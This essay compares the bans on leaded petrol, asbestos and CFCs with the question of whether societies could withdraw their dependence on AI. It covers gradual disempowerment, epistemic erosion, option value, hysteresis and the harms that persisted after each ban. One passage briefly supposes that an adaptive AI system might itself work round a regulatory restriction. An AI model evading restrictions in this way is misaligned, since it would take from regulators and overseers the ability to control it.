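# Reversing slow technological harm: lead, asbestos and CFCs compared with dependence on AI

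## The comparison and the argument built on it

Leaded petrol, asbestos and chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) came into mass use in the first half of the twentieth century. Each solved a practical problem cheaply and spread across most of the world, and each caused serious harm that took years or decades to show. Governments eventually acted against all three. Every country has removed lead from road fuel, CFC production has almost stopped, and many countries have banned asbestos.

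Since at least 2019, several writers have likened artificial intelligence to substances of this kind. Like them, AI is useful, is spreading into products where users do not notice it, and may have some effects that appear only late. The comparison raises the practical question of whether a society that came to regret its dependence on AI could withdraw it from use, as it withdrew lead from petrol. The question is most pressing for two harms that would arrive gradually: a loss of people's influence over economies and governments, and a decay of shared knowledge.

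### Three substances

Tetraethyl lead is a liquid that refiners mixed into petrol from the 1920s to prevent engine knock, which occurs when part of the fuel in a cylinder ignites at the wrong moment, wasting power and damaging the engine. Andrew Miller's essay *Mustard Gas, Dynamite, Leaded Gasoline, and A.I.* (Changing Lanes, 2024) recounts how Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors, found in 1921 that a lead additive cured knock. The lead survived combustion and left the exhaust as fine particles. People breathed these in, and small children picked them up on their hands from dust and soil and swallowed them. Inside the body, lead behaves chemically much like calcium, so it enters bone and the developing brain, where it interferes with signalling between nerve cells. Hannah Ritchie's *How the world eliminated lead from gasoline* (Our World in Data, 2022) lists raised blood pressure,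 kidney damage and impaired brain development in children among the effects, though no doctor could have traced a child's trouble at school to a particular car.

Asbestos is a group of minerals that split into thin, strong fibres and do not burn. Builders wrapped it round pipes and boilers, sprayed it on steel beams and mixed it into cement, and car makers put it in brake linings. It does little harm if left undisturbed, but cutting, drilling or slow decay releases fibres fine enough to reach the deepest parts of the lung. The body cannot dissolve or expel many of them. These stay in the lung or move into the lining of the chest, and keep the tissue inflamed for years. Some people develop scarring of the lungs (asbestosis), lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the chest lining. The latency, or time between exposure and the first signs of harm, is decades long. *Cognitive Pollution* (Third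 Bit, 2026) describes how the author's brother did cleanup work at a sawmill on Vancouver Island as a teenager and died of mesothelioma that appeared decades later.

CFCs are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine, and Midgley had a hand in these as well. Early household refrigerators ran on gases that were poisonous or flammable. CFCs were neither, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and plastic foams too. They react with almost nothing at ground level, which made them safe to handle and is also the reason they do damage. The gas lasts long enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks chlorine atoms off it. Each chlorine atom (Cl) then attacks ozone (O₃) in a cycle of two reactions:

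Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and starts again, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before some other reaction removes it. Over Antarctica, icy clouds set off a faster version of this cycle, which opens the ozone hole each spring. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light, so a thinner layer lets more of it reach the ground. Popular Science's *Thomas Midgley, Jr. may have been the most environmentally disastrous person* recalls the warning at the time that cancer and blindness would soar within decades if the loss continued.

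Lead and asbestos injure the people who take them in, and laboratories can detect them in blood or tissue. CFCs deplete the ozone layer, on which everyone relies, but do not poison their users at everyday concentrations. People who never owned a refrigerator are therefore harmed just as much as those who did. The harms feared from AI are closer to the harm from CFCs, since they too would be changes in shared conditions. However, instruments can measure ozone, and nobody has an equally good way to measure human influence or shared knowledge.

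### Two harms feared from AI

Disempowerment is the loss of people's ability to command resources or influence outcomes. The term in this sense comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that small, individually reasonable steps of automation could add up to an "effectively irreversible" loss. In one of its examples, a state that lives mainly on taxes from its citizens' labour has reason to keep them productive and give them some say. If the state instead drew most of its revenue from the profits of AI companies, it would have little financial reason to represent its citizens. This change would happen without a seizure of power or any single law to mark it, and elections might continue for years. This is a prediction based on incentives, and no country has yet gone through such a change.

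Epistemic erosion is a decline in a society's ability to form accurate shared beliefs and to correct false ones. A small case appears in Pluralistic's *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, the text of a speech by the novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow. Professors used to find reference letters tedious to write, so an employer could take the existence of a letter as a sign that the professor thought well of the student. A chatbot can now expand three bullet points into five paragraphs. A law professor whom Doctorow knows receives floods of such letters when advertising a post, and uses another chatbot to summarize them. This saves everyone time, but the existence of a letter is no longer a reliable sign of the professor's opinion. The story is one acquaintance's experience, so it shows how such a loss can happen but not how common it is.

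### Who has made the comparison

Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law at Harvard, has repeatedly compared AI to asbestos. The Berkman Klein Center (2019), the Harvard internet research centre where he is faculty director, quotes him as saying that machine learning is "all over the place" although nobody explicitly installed it, and that people may regret it only when it has become too hard to remove. The Berkman Klein Center (2020) later reported that he applied the comparison to medicine, where he worried about software that is useful but easily fooled. As an example, students at MIT had changed a few pixels in a picture of a cat and led Google's image software to label it guacamole with complete certainty. In The Harvard Crimson's *Fifteen Questions* (2023), he said that he could not tell what mixture of person and machine he was dealing with when he chatted with an airline's agent online,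 and that any serious problem with AI would be "awfully hard to retrofit".

Zittrain also described how accurate systems could do harm. The Berkman Klein Center's *Intellectual Debt* (2019) quotes him on machine answers that are consistently right but come without reasons. People who accept these answers and never look for the underlying theory accumulate what he calls intellectual debt, which is a plausible route to epistemic erosion.

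Doctorow calls AI "the asbestos in the walls of our technological society", but his reason is almost the opposite of that given by Kulveit and his co-authors. He thinks that AI cannot do the jobs managers buy it for, that the investment boom will collapse, and that firms will then be unable to find and rehire most of the workers they dismissed. He considers fears of a machine takeover absurd. He should therefore not be cited as support for the disempowerment argument, though his point about rehiring is relevant to withdrawing AI.

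Bjarnason, in *AI and Asbestos*, uses the comparison to criticise people who admit the harms of AI but carry on because they have found good uses for it. He suggests replacing "AI" with "asbestos" in their sentences, and notes that the industry defended asbestos in the same way, by pointing to cheaper car parts and cheaper water purification. Third Bit offers a second analogy that complicates this one. Synthetic opioids have destroyed hundreds of thousands of lives, but they made the last months of the author's brother bearable, and the author would fight both a ban on them and their complete deregulation. Changing Lanes draws the lesson from leaded petrol that a tool can solve a narrow problem while causing a broader one, and that the remedy is to heed critics before the tool spreads. This advice does not cover what to do once the tool has spread.

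Several writers instead compare AI with substances that are still with us. Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* compares it with PFAS, synthetic compounds that hardly break down and have reached water supplies and human blood. The Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* makes the same comparison in an interview with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has spent nearly three decades fighting PFAS manufacturers. Just Security's *AI is the New Plastics. Can We Govern it Better?* compares AI with plastics, whose production is still rising more than a century after their invention.

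The choice of substances to compare with AI largely determines the conclusion. Lead in petrol is a familiar example because governments got rid of it. Plastics and PFAS were also useful, and their effects were also slow to appear, but they remain in use. Lead, asbestos and CFCs are chosen partly because they were withdrawn, so on their own they can show at most that withdrawal is sometimes possible.

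### The optimistic argument

None of these writers was setting out to prove that society could reverse its dependence on AI. The case for thinking so is a reconstruction, and it runs as follows:

1. The harms from leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs were slow and diffuse.
2. They stopped growing once governments banned the substance and industry found substitutes.
3. The harms feared from AI, disempowerment and epistemic erosion, are slow and diffuse too.
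4. So people could halt them in the same way once they had recognised them.

Ritchie expresses the hope behind this argument in Our World in Data, though she does not mention AI. Nearly every country in sub-Saharan Africa still used leaded petrol in 2002, and all of them had banned it by 2006. She concludes that "this same pace could be replicated in other important areas". A harm that builds up over decades does give some grounds for hope, because it leaves time to notice it and respond.

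The argument has a gap, however. According to premises 1 and 3, the chemical harms and the AI harms are both slow and diffuse, but slowness did not make the bans succeed and, if anything, delayed them. According to premise 2, they succeeded because governments could enforce them and because a substitute did the same job well enough for users to give up the original. The conclusion follows only if AI also allows an enforceable ban and an adequate substitute.

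Premise 2 is also too generous. People kept dying of asbestos long after their exposure ended, and the ozone layer has been slow to recover, so the use of a substance can have "stopped growing" while the number of its victims is still rising. The conclusion's phrase "once they had recognised them" also leaves unclear who must do the recognising. Changing Lanes reports that Alice Hamilton, a specialist in industrial poisons at Harvard Medical School, warned in 1925 that lead in petrol endangered public health, but leaded fuel remained standard for another fifty years.

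### Four claimed differences

Pessimists accept that the bans worked but argue that AI is too unlike a chemical for that success to carry over. They claim four differences.

One difference is economic dependence. Motorists depended on petrol, not on the lead in it, so they gave up almost nothing once refiners could prevent knock by other means. AI systems increasingly do the work itself, and a firm that abandoned them might have to find people for a wide range of tasks while its rivals kept using AI. The variety of uses deepens this dependence. Just Security contrasts the combustion engine, which nobody would fit to a toothbrush, with AI, which companies now put in toothbrushes, toys and facial recognition. Still, refrigeration firms depended heavily on CFCs, so the difference may be one of degree.

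The second is adaptation. A molecule of tetraethyl lead has the same properties after a ban as before it. An adaptive system changes its behaviour in response to its surroundings, including attempts to restrict it, so a rule written for its old behaviour may miss the new one. Elicitation makes a related point, that the set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, whereas AI models keep multiplying and minor changes can alter how safe they are. This point is weaker because developers make those changes, and chemical firms have likewise replaced restricted compounds with close relatives. AI would differ from chemicals if a system could itself work round a restriction.

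Another part of the reply is that people may lose the skills needed to go back. Refiners who removed lead from petrol still employed people who knew how to make fuel. If machines write the essays, read the scans and draft the contracts for a generation, the people who could resume that work may have retired, and their successors may never have learned it. Just Security expects that college graduates may soon be unable to write an essay without AI. Doctorow describes an earlier stage of the same problem, in which dismissed workers have scattered and are hard to rehire. He has a low opinion of the technology, but his point would also apply to better systems, because they would give employers more reason to dismiss people and a later withdrawal would leave more posts to fill.

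The last claimed difference is that AI could impair the research needed to detect its harms. In the 1970s, the researcher Herbert Needleman measured lead in children's teeth and compared it with how they did at school. The lead did not affect his instruments, but researchers who study the effects of AI may increasingly use AI to gather, summarise and judge the evidence. A flaw in the systems could then distort research into that flaw. Just Security adds that almost 65 percent of Americans do not recognise when they are using AI. That figure alone does not distinguish AI from asbestos, since few office workers knew there was asbestos above their ceiling tiles.

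These differences weaken separate parts of the optimistic argument. Economic dependence and lost skills make a substitute harder to find, and the loss of skills grows with every year of delay. Adaptation could undermine a ban, and damage to detection could prevent people from recognizing the harm, in which case nobody would propose one.

Each of them also depends on the historical assumptions that substitutes for the chemicals were readily available, that producers did not find ways around the rules, and that detection methods were sound. Some of these assumptions may be false. Heavy dependence and poor evidence count for less against withdrawing AI if governments banned lead despite both. But if the bans succeeded only under unusually favourable conditions, even a technology much like these chemicals might escape a ban. The comparison with AI therefore requires examining the bans first,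 starting with what it means to say that they reversed a harm.

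## What it means to reverse a harm

Reversing a harm can mean stopping its source, stopping its growth, repairing the damage, or keeping the ability to decide to do any of these. For CFCs, it can mean that factories stopped making them, that the ozone layer stopped thinning, or that it recovered, and these can happen decades apart. A society can manage one of the four and fail at the others, so the claim that people could "reverse" their dependence on AI is unclear until we know which one is meant.

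### Four senses of reversal

Stopping the source means adding no more of the harmful thing. CFC-12, once a standard gas in refrigerators and car air conditioners, shows how hard this is. The world had phased out its production and consumption by 2010, according to Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China*, but the gas kept escaping from old equipment and foam. Laube, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2022), in *Update on Ozone-Depleting Substances (ODSs) and Other Gases of Interest*, estimate that about 25,000 tonnes reached the air in 2020, give or take 20,000. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls these gases, also lets factories use some ozone-depleting compounds as raw materials for other chemicals, and some of this feedstock leaks. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) reports a projection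 that these leaks will delay the ozone layer's full recovery by about seven years.

A harm can stop growing before its source is eliminated. The concentration of CFC-12 fell by about 2.8 percent between 2016 and 2020 although equipment was still leaking, because sunlight destroyed more of the gas than escaped. Harm from asbestos stops growing only after the source is eliminated, because the diseases it causes take a long time to appear. A fall in the main compound also does not guarantee a fall in related ones. Laube and colleagues found that three rarer gases, CFC-13, CFC-113a and CFC-115, were still becoming more abundant in 2020, and the main causes were unknown.

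Repair means returning to a baseline, the unaffected condition against which the harm is measured. For ozone, scientists use the level of chlorine and bromine in the stratosphere in 1980. Laube and colleagues calculate that by 2020 the level had come 37 percent of the way back over the middle latitudes and 23 percent over the poles. Refrigerators had been leaking CFCs for decades before 1980, so even a full return to that year's level would not restore the original atmosphere. Damage can also get worse for a year while its cause recedes. The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual winds (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). Paul Newman, who has long led NASA's ozone research, estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air had held as much of the ozone-depleting chemicals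 as it did in 2000.

Keeping the ability to decide means still having the knowledge, legal authority and practical alternatives needed to act. A country can have this ability and not use it. The United States could have acted at once on Alice Hamilton's warning about leaded petrol, but it did not. A source of harm can also stop without anyone deciding to stop it. If investment in AI collapsed, as Doctorow expects, firms might lose their systems because their suppliers had failed.

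This last sense matters more for AI than for the chemicals. CFCs in the stratosphere do not make a parliament less able to ban them, but disempowerment would take away the influence people need to reverse it, and epistemic erosion would weaken the knowledge they would act on.

### Stocks, flows and lifetimes

A short equation explains why stopping a source and repairing the damage can lie so far apart:

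dS/dt = E − S/τ

S is the stock, here the tonnes of CFC-12 in the atmosphere. E is the flow, the tonnes that escape into it each year. τ (tau) is the lifetime, the average number of years a molecule survives before ultraviolet light breaks it up. Dividing the stock by the lifetime gives the amount that disappears each year. The rate at which the stock changes, dS/dt, is the amount added each year minus the amount removed.

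CFC-12 has an average lifetime of about 100 years, so the atmosphere destroys about 1 percent of the stock each year. Laube and colleagues put its concentration in 2020 at 499 parts per trillion, which corresponds to roughly 10 million tonnes, so the atmosphere was destroying about 100,000 tonnes a year. Emissions were only about 33,000 tonnes in 2016 and 25,000 in 2020. The stock should therefore have shrunk by about 0.7 percent a year, or 2.8 percent over the four years, which matches the measured fall. This match checks the arithmetic but does not independently confirm the lifetime, because the scientists inferred the emissions from a model that already assumes one.

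The stock stops growing as soon as E drops below S/τ, even if emissions are not zero. But if emissions stayed at 25,000 tonnes a year for ever, the stock would fall only to E × τ, or 2.5 million tonnes.

Suppose instead that all emissions ceased today. The stock after t years would be

S(t) = S₀ × e^(−t/τ)

where S₀ is the stock at the start and e is about 2.718. After 50 years the remaining fraction is e^(−0.5), or 61 percent. After 100 years it is e^(−1), or 37 percent. An average lifetime of a century thus does not mean that the gas is gone within a century, and even halving the stock takes about 69 years. The round figure of 100 years appears in an older reference table, *Chlorofluorocarbons*. Recent assessments use 102 years, which leaves 61 percent after 50 years and 38 percent after 100.

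Nobody has measured a stock of dependence on AI, so for AI the equation can only help organise questions, such as how long dependence would last. CFC-12 breaks down on its own, but dependence might not fade if firms merely stopped adopting new systems. If it didn't fade, its lifetime, τ, would be infinite, and ending the flow would leave the stock at its highest level.

Another concerns the flow. In the equation, E does not depend on S, which is reasonable for CFCs, because gas already in the air does not lead anyone to buy another refrigerator. Firms that use AI, on the other hand, may put pressure on their competitors to adopt it as well. If each unit of existing dependence brought in g new units a year, E would equal g × S and the equation would become

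dS/dt = (g − 1/τ) × S

If g is greater than 1/τ, dependence would grow exponentially even without further outside influence. Whether real economies behave this way is an empirical question, but if they do, the history of lead, asbestos and CFCs is a poor guide to how quickly the growth would stop.

### What makes a loss irreversible

The amount of CFC-12 in the atmosphere will eventually fall almost to zero, but a person who is forty today will not live to see it. Whether such a harm is reversible depends partly on the definition. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, points out that every loss is irreversible in some sense because time runs in one direction. Someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Losing a wisdom tooth is also permanent, but it does not call for special precautions.

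Sunstein therefore doubts that a clean line separates reversible from irreversible changes. People can restore many damaged places, but the cost and time required vary. No amount of money can undo the most extreme losses, such as deaths. The word "irreversible" is thus of little use without a measure of what restoration would cost and how much the lost thing was worth.

Sunstein then distinguishes two ideas that environmentalists may have in mind when they use the word. The first, from economics, is that when people are unsure how bad a harm will be, it can be worth paying to keep their choices open until they know more. The second, from environmental ethics, is that some losses are incommensurable, meaning the lost thing differs in kind from whatever might compensate for it. An artificial watercourse may carry as much water as the wild river it replaces, but people who valued the river for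 its history have still lost it. He adds that incommensurable goods are not infinitely valuable. People trade them against other things all the time, and will spend only so much to save a species.

Both ideas apply to the claim by Kulveit and his co-authors that disempowerment could be "effectively irreversible". On the economic reading, the loss is serious because it removes later choices, including the choice to go back. On the ethical reading, it would be serious even if AI systems ran the economy well, because prosperity under their management is not a substitute for self-government. Someone who cares only about prosperity will not accept the ethical argument but may still accept the economic one.

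In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) mentions losses for which outsiders can never know whether the repair was sufficient. A society whose shared knowledge had decayed might also be unable to know whether it had recovered enough, since it would have to judge with the faculties that had been damaged.

### The value of keeping a choice open

The economic idea goes back to 1974, when Arrow and Fisher published *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and the economist Claude Henry independently reached a similar result. In Sunstein's retelling, Arrow and Fisher describe a redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve or open to loggers. The authorities do not yet know how much future visitors will value the forest. If they preserve it, they can still fell it later, but felling it is effectively final.

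Suppose logging the forest earns 10 in each of two periods. If the forest is left standing, it is worth 7 in the first period and either 0 or 18 in the second, with equal chances, so 9 on average. Logging seems better in both periods, since 10 exceeds both 7 and 9.

But suppose the authorities will learn the forest's true value before the second period. If they have preserved it until then, they can log it if it turns out to be worth 0, and earn 10, or keep it if it turns out to be worth 18. The average of 10 and 18 is 14. Ignoring interest, the possibilities compare as follows:

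| Choice in the first period | First period | Second period (average) | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Log now | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Preserve, and learn nothing new | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Preserve, and learn the forest's value | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| Log now, if restoring the forest were free | 10 | 14 | 24 |

Waiting comes out ahead, 21 to 20, even though the forest was worth less than the timber in each period taken separately. The comparison uses plain averages, so the result does not depend on risk aversion. It depends on learning, because waiting would yield only 17 without it, and on irreversibility, because the authorities could safely log at once if restoring the forest cost nothing.

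Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, which Traeger (2014) distinguishes in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The first, from Arrow and Fisher's tradition and often called quasi-option value, is what learning is worth once the forest has been preserved. In the example this is 14 − 10, or 4. The second, from the theory of business investment, is the net gain from preserving the forest, which is 21 − 20, or 1. The difference of 3 is the income the authorities give up by not logging in the first period.

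That sacrifice could easily be larger. If the standing forest were worth only 5 in the first period, waiting would bring 19, less than logging now would, and the authorities should log at once. Option value is a reason to accept some loss in order to wait, but the loss can be too large.

"Waiting" can also mean two opposite things. The authorities Arrow and Fisher describe wait by holding off from an irreversible act, whereas a regulator who waits for more evidence about a pollutant lets an irreversible process continue. About 61 percent of each tonne of CFC-12 that escaped while governments deliberated is still in the air fifty years later. Regulators facing such a pollutant preserve choice by restricting it first and relaxing the rules if the danger proves small.

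But precautions can also cause irreversible losses. An OECD chapter on cost–benefit analysis notes that policy costs may be irreversible too, for instance when firms must buy equipment that has only one use. Sunstein describes a forest where a court order against a logging road would have stopped workers from removing diseased trees, and so let the infection spread. Similarly, a hospital that postpones an accurate diagnostic system until it has better evidence keeps its options open, but some patients whose illness the system would have caught may die in the meantime.

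Another argument for delay is that later generations will probably be richer and better informed, and so better able to deal with problems. Sunstein takes this argument seriously for climate change, but warns that delay may also leave those generations with fewer choices. The argument is even weaker for disempowerment, because greater wealth would help future people only if they still controlled how to use it.

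People can also lose some of their ability to choose before anything physical has happened. Sunstein discusses an opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, about officials who approve a project without studying its environmental effects. Breyer reasoned that the harm begins with the uninformed decision, because officials are less likely to tear down a nearly finished project than to cancel one that has barely begun. An organisation runs the same risk if it rebuilds its work around an AI system and plans to evaluate the system later.

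Flexibility is not always worth having, though. People sometimes bind themselves because they distrust their future judgement, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Sunstein calls the benefit of this precommitment value. For example, a constitutional rule that only humans may serve as judges would give up some flexibility to resist later pressure to save money.

### Hysteresis

Breyer's officials may be reluctant because they are attached to their project, but even a perfectly rational decision-maker can stay with a choice after the reason for it has gone. This is an example of hysteresis, in which a system does not return to its earlier state when the cause of a change is removed.

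Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm that must pay one sunk (unrecoverable) cost to enter a market and another to leave it, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. Suppose each unit costs 10 to make, entering costs 40 and leaving costs 20 per unit of yearly output, and the interest rate is 5 percent. Yearly interest is then 2 on the entry cost and 1 on the exit cost, so a firm that expected today's price to last forever would enter if the price were above 12 and leave if it were below 9.

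Uncertainty about the price pushes these thresholds further apart. At a price slightly above 12, the firm gains by waiting to see whether the price holds, since it cannot recover the 40 if the price drops. At a price slightly below 9, it gains by staying longer, since leaving and coming back would mean paying both costs. Both gains are option values like the one that protected the forest, but the second keeps the firm in a market it has already entered.

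If the price starts at 11, rises far enough to bring the firm in, and then returns to 11, the firm stays, although it had earlier stayed out at that price. Restoring the original conditions has therefore not restored the original situation. Dixit found that the effect was significant even when sunk costs were small, and *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis*, a paper on the same problem under broader assumptions, shows that the gap between the thresholds tends to widen as these costs grow. It also finds that well-entrenched firms are more likely to leave when changes in conditions are more persistent. If this carries over to regulation, a restriction that firms expect to last should lead more of them to change what they do than one they expect to outlive.

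Hysteresis is different from the slow recovery of the ozone layer. In the stock equation, returning emissions to their old level eventually returns the stock to its old level. With hysteresis, restoring the old conditions is not enough, however long they last, and conditions must move past the point at which the change began. An insurer that dismissed its claims staff when AI became 20 percent cheaper would have to recruit and train replacements before it could go back, so it would not do so merely because the 20 percent saving had disappeared. A tax large enough to have prevented the switch could therefore be too small to undo it, though a larger one might.

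## Why harm continued after lead, asbestos and CFCs were banned

Lead, asbestos and CFCs kept causing harm after they were banned, for simpler reasons than hysteresis. A ban stops new supply but does not remove the fibres already in lungs and ceilings, the lead in bone and soil, or the CFCs in old foam and in the air. How long the harm lasts depends on how quickly these materials disappear and how long after exposure illness develops.

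### Asbestos

Britain has kept a full register of mesothelioma deaths since 1968. Asbestos causes nearly every case, and most patients die within a year of diagnosis, so yearly deaths closely track new cases. *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain from 2002 to 2050* (Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues, 2005) records 153 deaths in 1968 and 1,848 in 2001. By then Britain had banned every type of asbestos, starting with blue and brown, the most dangerous, in 1985 and ending with white, the last in use, in 1999. But deaths kept rising. The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, reports in *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026) that they averaged 2,508 a year in 2011–2020, over a third more than in 2001. Deaths fell to 2,255 in 2023 and to a provisional 2,146 in 2024.

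Mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, typically takes at least 30 years to appear, and often more than 60. In the model that Hodgson and colleagues preferred, the yearly risk from a given exposure is proportional to the time since that exposure raised to the power 2.6, so doubling the time multiplies the risk by about six. A carpenter who breathed in fibres at the age of 20 in 1965 ran little risk from them in 1985, when Britain banned the worst types, but a much higher risk in 2015, when he was 70.

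British exposure to asbestos had fallen steeply long before the last ban, in 1999. Industry used asbestos most widely between 1950 and 1980, and exposure across the population peaked in the 1960s. By 2000 it was down to about 4 percent of that peak, according to an official assessment that Hodgson and colleagues used, so the ban could prevent only the exposure that remained. People dying now mostly breathed in the fibres decades ago, so neither the rise in deaths after 1999 nor the recent fall shows whether the ban worked. If the latency is 30 years, the ban could hardly affect the number of deaths before about 2030.

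Total deaths are thus a poor guide to whether exposure has stopped. Death rates by age and generation, and measurements of asbestos in people's lungs, can show success many years earlier. Men born in the late 1930s, who were young when asbestos use was at its height, have among the highest death rates at any given age, and each later generation has tended to have lower ones. Over 70 percent of deaths now occur after the age of 75, and deaths in that group are still increasing while deaths before 65 decline. The Health and Safety Executive reports that the amount of asbestos in people's lungs fell steadily with each later birth year from 1945 to 1965, in step with death rates up to the age of 50. It kept falling for people born later, who are still too young for their death rates to show much.

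Forecasters found the peak hard to predict even though they knew the cause and had decades of records. A projection based on deaths up to 1991 put the peak at 2,700 to 3,300 male deaths a year around 2020. Recent deaths no longer fitted this projection, so Hodgson and colleagues built a model based on past exposure instead. They predicted a peak of 1,950 to 2,450 deaths a year, men and women together, between 2011 and 2015. Male deaths averaged 2,091 a year in 2011–2020, well below the older forecast, but the average for both sexes together was above the newer forecast's range.

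Hodgson and colleagues also expected about 65,000 deaths between 2002 and 2050. Official counts already total roughly 53,000 for 2002–2024, so the total will probably pass 65,000 in the early 2030s, nearly twenty years earlier than forecast. The latest projections show deaths falling through the 2020s and 2030s. But women's deaths may not clearly decline until the end of the 2020s, possibly because heavy exposure ended first in industries that employed mostly men, such as shipbuilding, and continued longer in construction.

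The regulator's companion report, *Asbestos-related disease statistics, Great Britain 2026* (2026), estimates that all asbestos-related diseases, including mesothelioma, cause around 5,000 deaths a year. This total assumes about one asbestos-related lung cancer for every mesothelioma, which is uncertain. One study found a ratio of only 0.55 among British men born in the 1940s, which would lower the total by about 1,000. Asbestosis, an irreversible scarring of the lungs, appeared without mesothelioma on 503 death certificates in 2024, compared with about 100 a year in the late 1970s.

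Much of the asbestos that builders installed is still in place. British law requires whoever is responsible for a workplace or public building to find any asbestos, keep track of its condition and prevent people from disturbing it. It does not generally require removal, because careless removal can release more fibres than leaving the material alone. The amount of asbestos in buildings therefore falls mainly when owners refurbish or demolish them, which is also when workers are most likely to breathe in the fibres.

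Past deaths show who is at risk from the asbestos still in buildings. One study cited by the Health and Safety Executive attributed about 46 percent of mesotheliomas among men born in the 1940s to building work, and 17 percent to carpentry alone. A major reason was that carpenters cut and drilled fireproof insulation board containing brown asbestos. People who never handled asbestos also fell ill. Only about a third of the cases among British women in the 2000s came from their own work or from living with an asbestos worker. The rest probably came from low exposure to many sources, including the buildings where these women grew up and worked, but investigators can rarely trace a case to a particular building.

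Nobody knows how many more deaths the remaining asbestos will cause. Hodgson and colleagues assumed that exposure, as a share of its peak, would fall from 4 percent in 2000 to 2 percent in 2010 and 0.75 percent in 2050. They could not test that assumption against death records, because exposure in the previous twenty years had caused almost no deaths yet. The regulator's projections beyond 2040 have the same problem.

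### Lead

Lead in people's blood fell much faster than deaths from asbestos. US refiners began cutting lead in petrol in the 1970s. Pirkle, Brody and colleagues (1994), in *The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States*, compared national health surveys from 1976–1980 and 1988–1991. Average blood lead in people aged 1 to 74 fell by 78 percent, from 12.8 to 2.8 micrograms per decilitre (a tenth of a litre). Pirkle and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to the removal of lead from petrol and from the solder in food cans. Most of the improvement happened before the United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

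Blood tests understate how much lead remains in the body. Half of the lead in blood leaves it within about a month, so a test mainly shows recent exposure. Most of the lead in an adult's body is in bone, where it can stay for decades. It returns to the blood when bone breaks down faster than usual, as in pregnancy and old age. A woman who lived beside a busy road as a child in 1970 could therefore pass lead from its traffic to her unborn child in 1995.

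The effects on the brain can last longer still. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated how much IQ Americans alive in 2015 had lost to lead. They estimated each generation's blood lead levels in early childhood from national blood surveys or, for people born before the surveys began, from leaded petrol sales at the time. They then used a published relation between childhood blood lead and IQ to calculate the average loss for each birth year, and multiplied it by the number of people born that year.

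Americans lost an estimated 824 million IQ points to lead, or 2.6 per person. People born between 1966 and 1970, when leaded petrol was near its height, lost an average of 5.9 points. These figures are estimates because most of the older people never had their blood tested as children. The blood levels also include lead from paint, pipes and food as well as petrol. A loss of a few points is too small to notice in one person, but across a whole population it makes severe learning difficulties more common. The people who lost most are now between 56 and 60, so lead will continue to affect the American workforce for years.

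Lead also remains outdoors. It is an element, so it cannot break down, and wind and traffic still stir up the lead that car exhausts left on roads and in soil. For *Strong evidence for the continued contribution of lead deposited during the 20th century to the atmospheric environment in London of today* (2021), Resongles, Dietze and colleagues collected airborne particles in the city between 2014 and 2018, well over a decade after Britain had stopped general sales of leaded petrol. They measured the proportions of different isotopes, which are forms of lead with slightly different masses. These proportions vary between ores, so they differ between lead from petrol and lead from many other sources. The particles resembled road dust and topsoil, and the researchers estimated that between 32 and 43 percent of the lead in them had come from petrol, give or take about 10 percentage points. London's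 air now contains far less lead than in the 1980s, but at the busiest site the level had hardly changed in a decade. Much of what is left comes from old deposits, which a ban on leaded fuel cannot reduce.

Petrol was not the only source of lead. Many countries have banned lead in household paint and new water pipes, but older houses often still contain both lead paint and lead pipes. This lead can do little harm for years and then become dangerous. In 2014, officials in Flint, Michigan, switched the city to more corrosive river water without treating it to limit pipe corrosion. Lead dissolved into the tap water, and more of the city's children had high blood lead levels.

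Lead exposure remains high in poorer countries even without leaded road fuel. *The Toxic Truth* (UNICEF and the charity Pure Earth, 2020) estimated that up to 800 million children, about one in three worldwide, had at least 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood. Workshops that melt down old car batteries are an important source, and others include paint, glazed pottery, metal cookware and spices brightened with lead pigment. *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults* (Larsen and Sánchez-Triana, 2023) estimated that lead caused 5.5 million adult deaths from heart disease and strokes in 2019. This was about six times an earlier estimate, largely because it included ways lead damages the heart and arteries besides raising blood pressure. The true number is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates are large, and the harm continued as the last countries were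 giving up leaded petrol.

### CFCs

Two stocks of CFCs have to shrink in turn. The first, called the bank, is the gas still held in equipment and materials. Manufacturers used CFCs to blow the bubbles in insulating foam, and the gas stayed inside. It leaks out slowly while the foam is in a wall or refrigerator, and keeps leaking after the foam is thrown away. IT-Online's *2025 ozone hole ranks as 5th-smallest since 1992* (2025), which carries a report by the US agencies NASA and NOAA, lists old building insulation and landfills among the places where banned chemicals persist.

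If foam lost 3 percent of its remaining CFC gas each year, half would remain after about 23 years and about a fifth after 50. Slow leaks like this kept CFC-12 emissions going long after the phase-out, and the escaped gas adds to the stock in the atmosphere, which shrinks even more slowly. The Montreal Protocol restricts production and consumption but does not oblige countries to collect gas from old products. Countries could still have the CFCs in discarded refrigerators extracted and destroyed at a plant, but there is no practical way to recover the gas once it has escaped.

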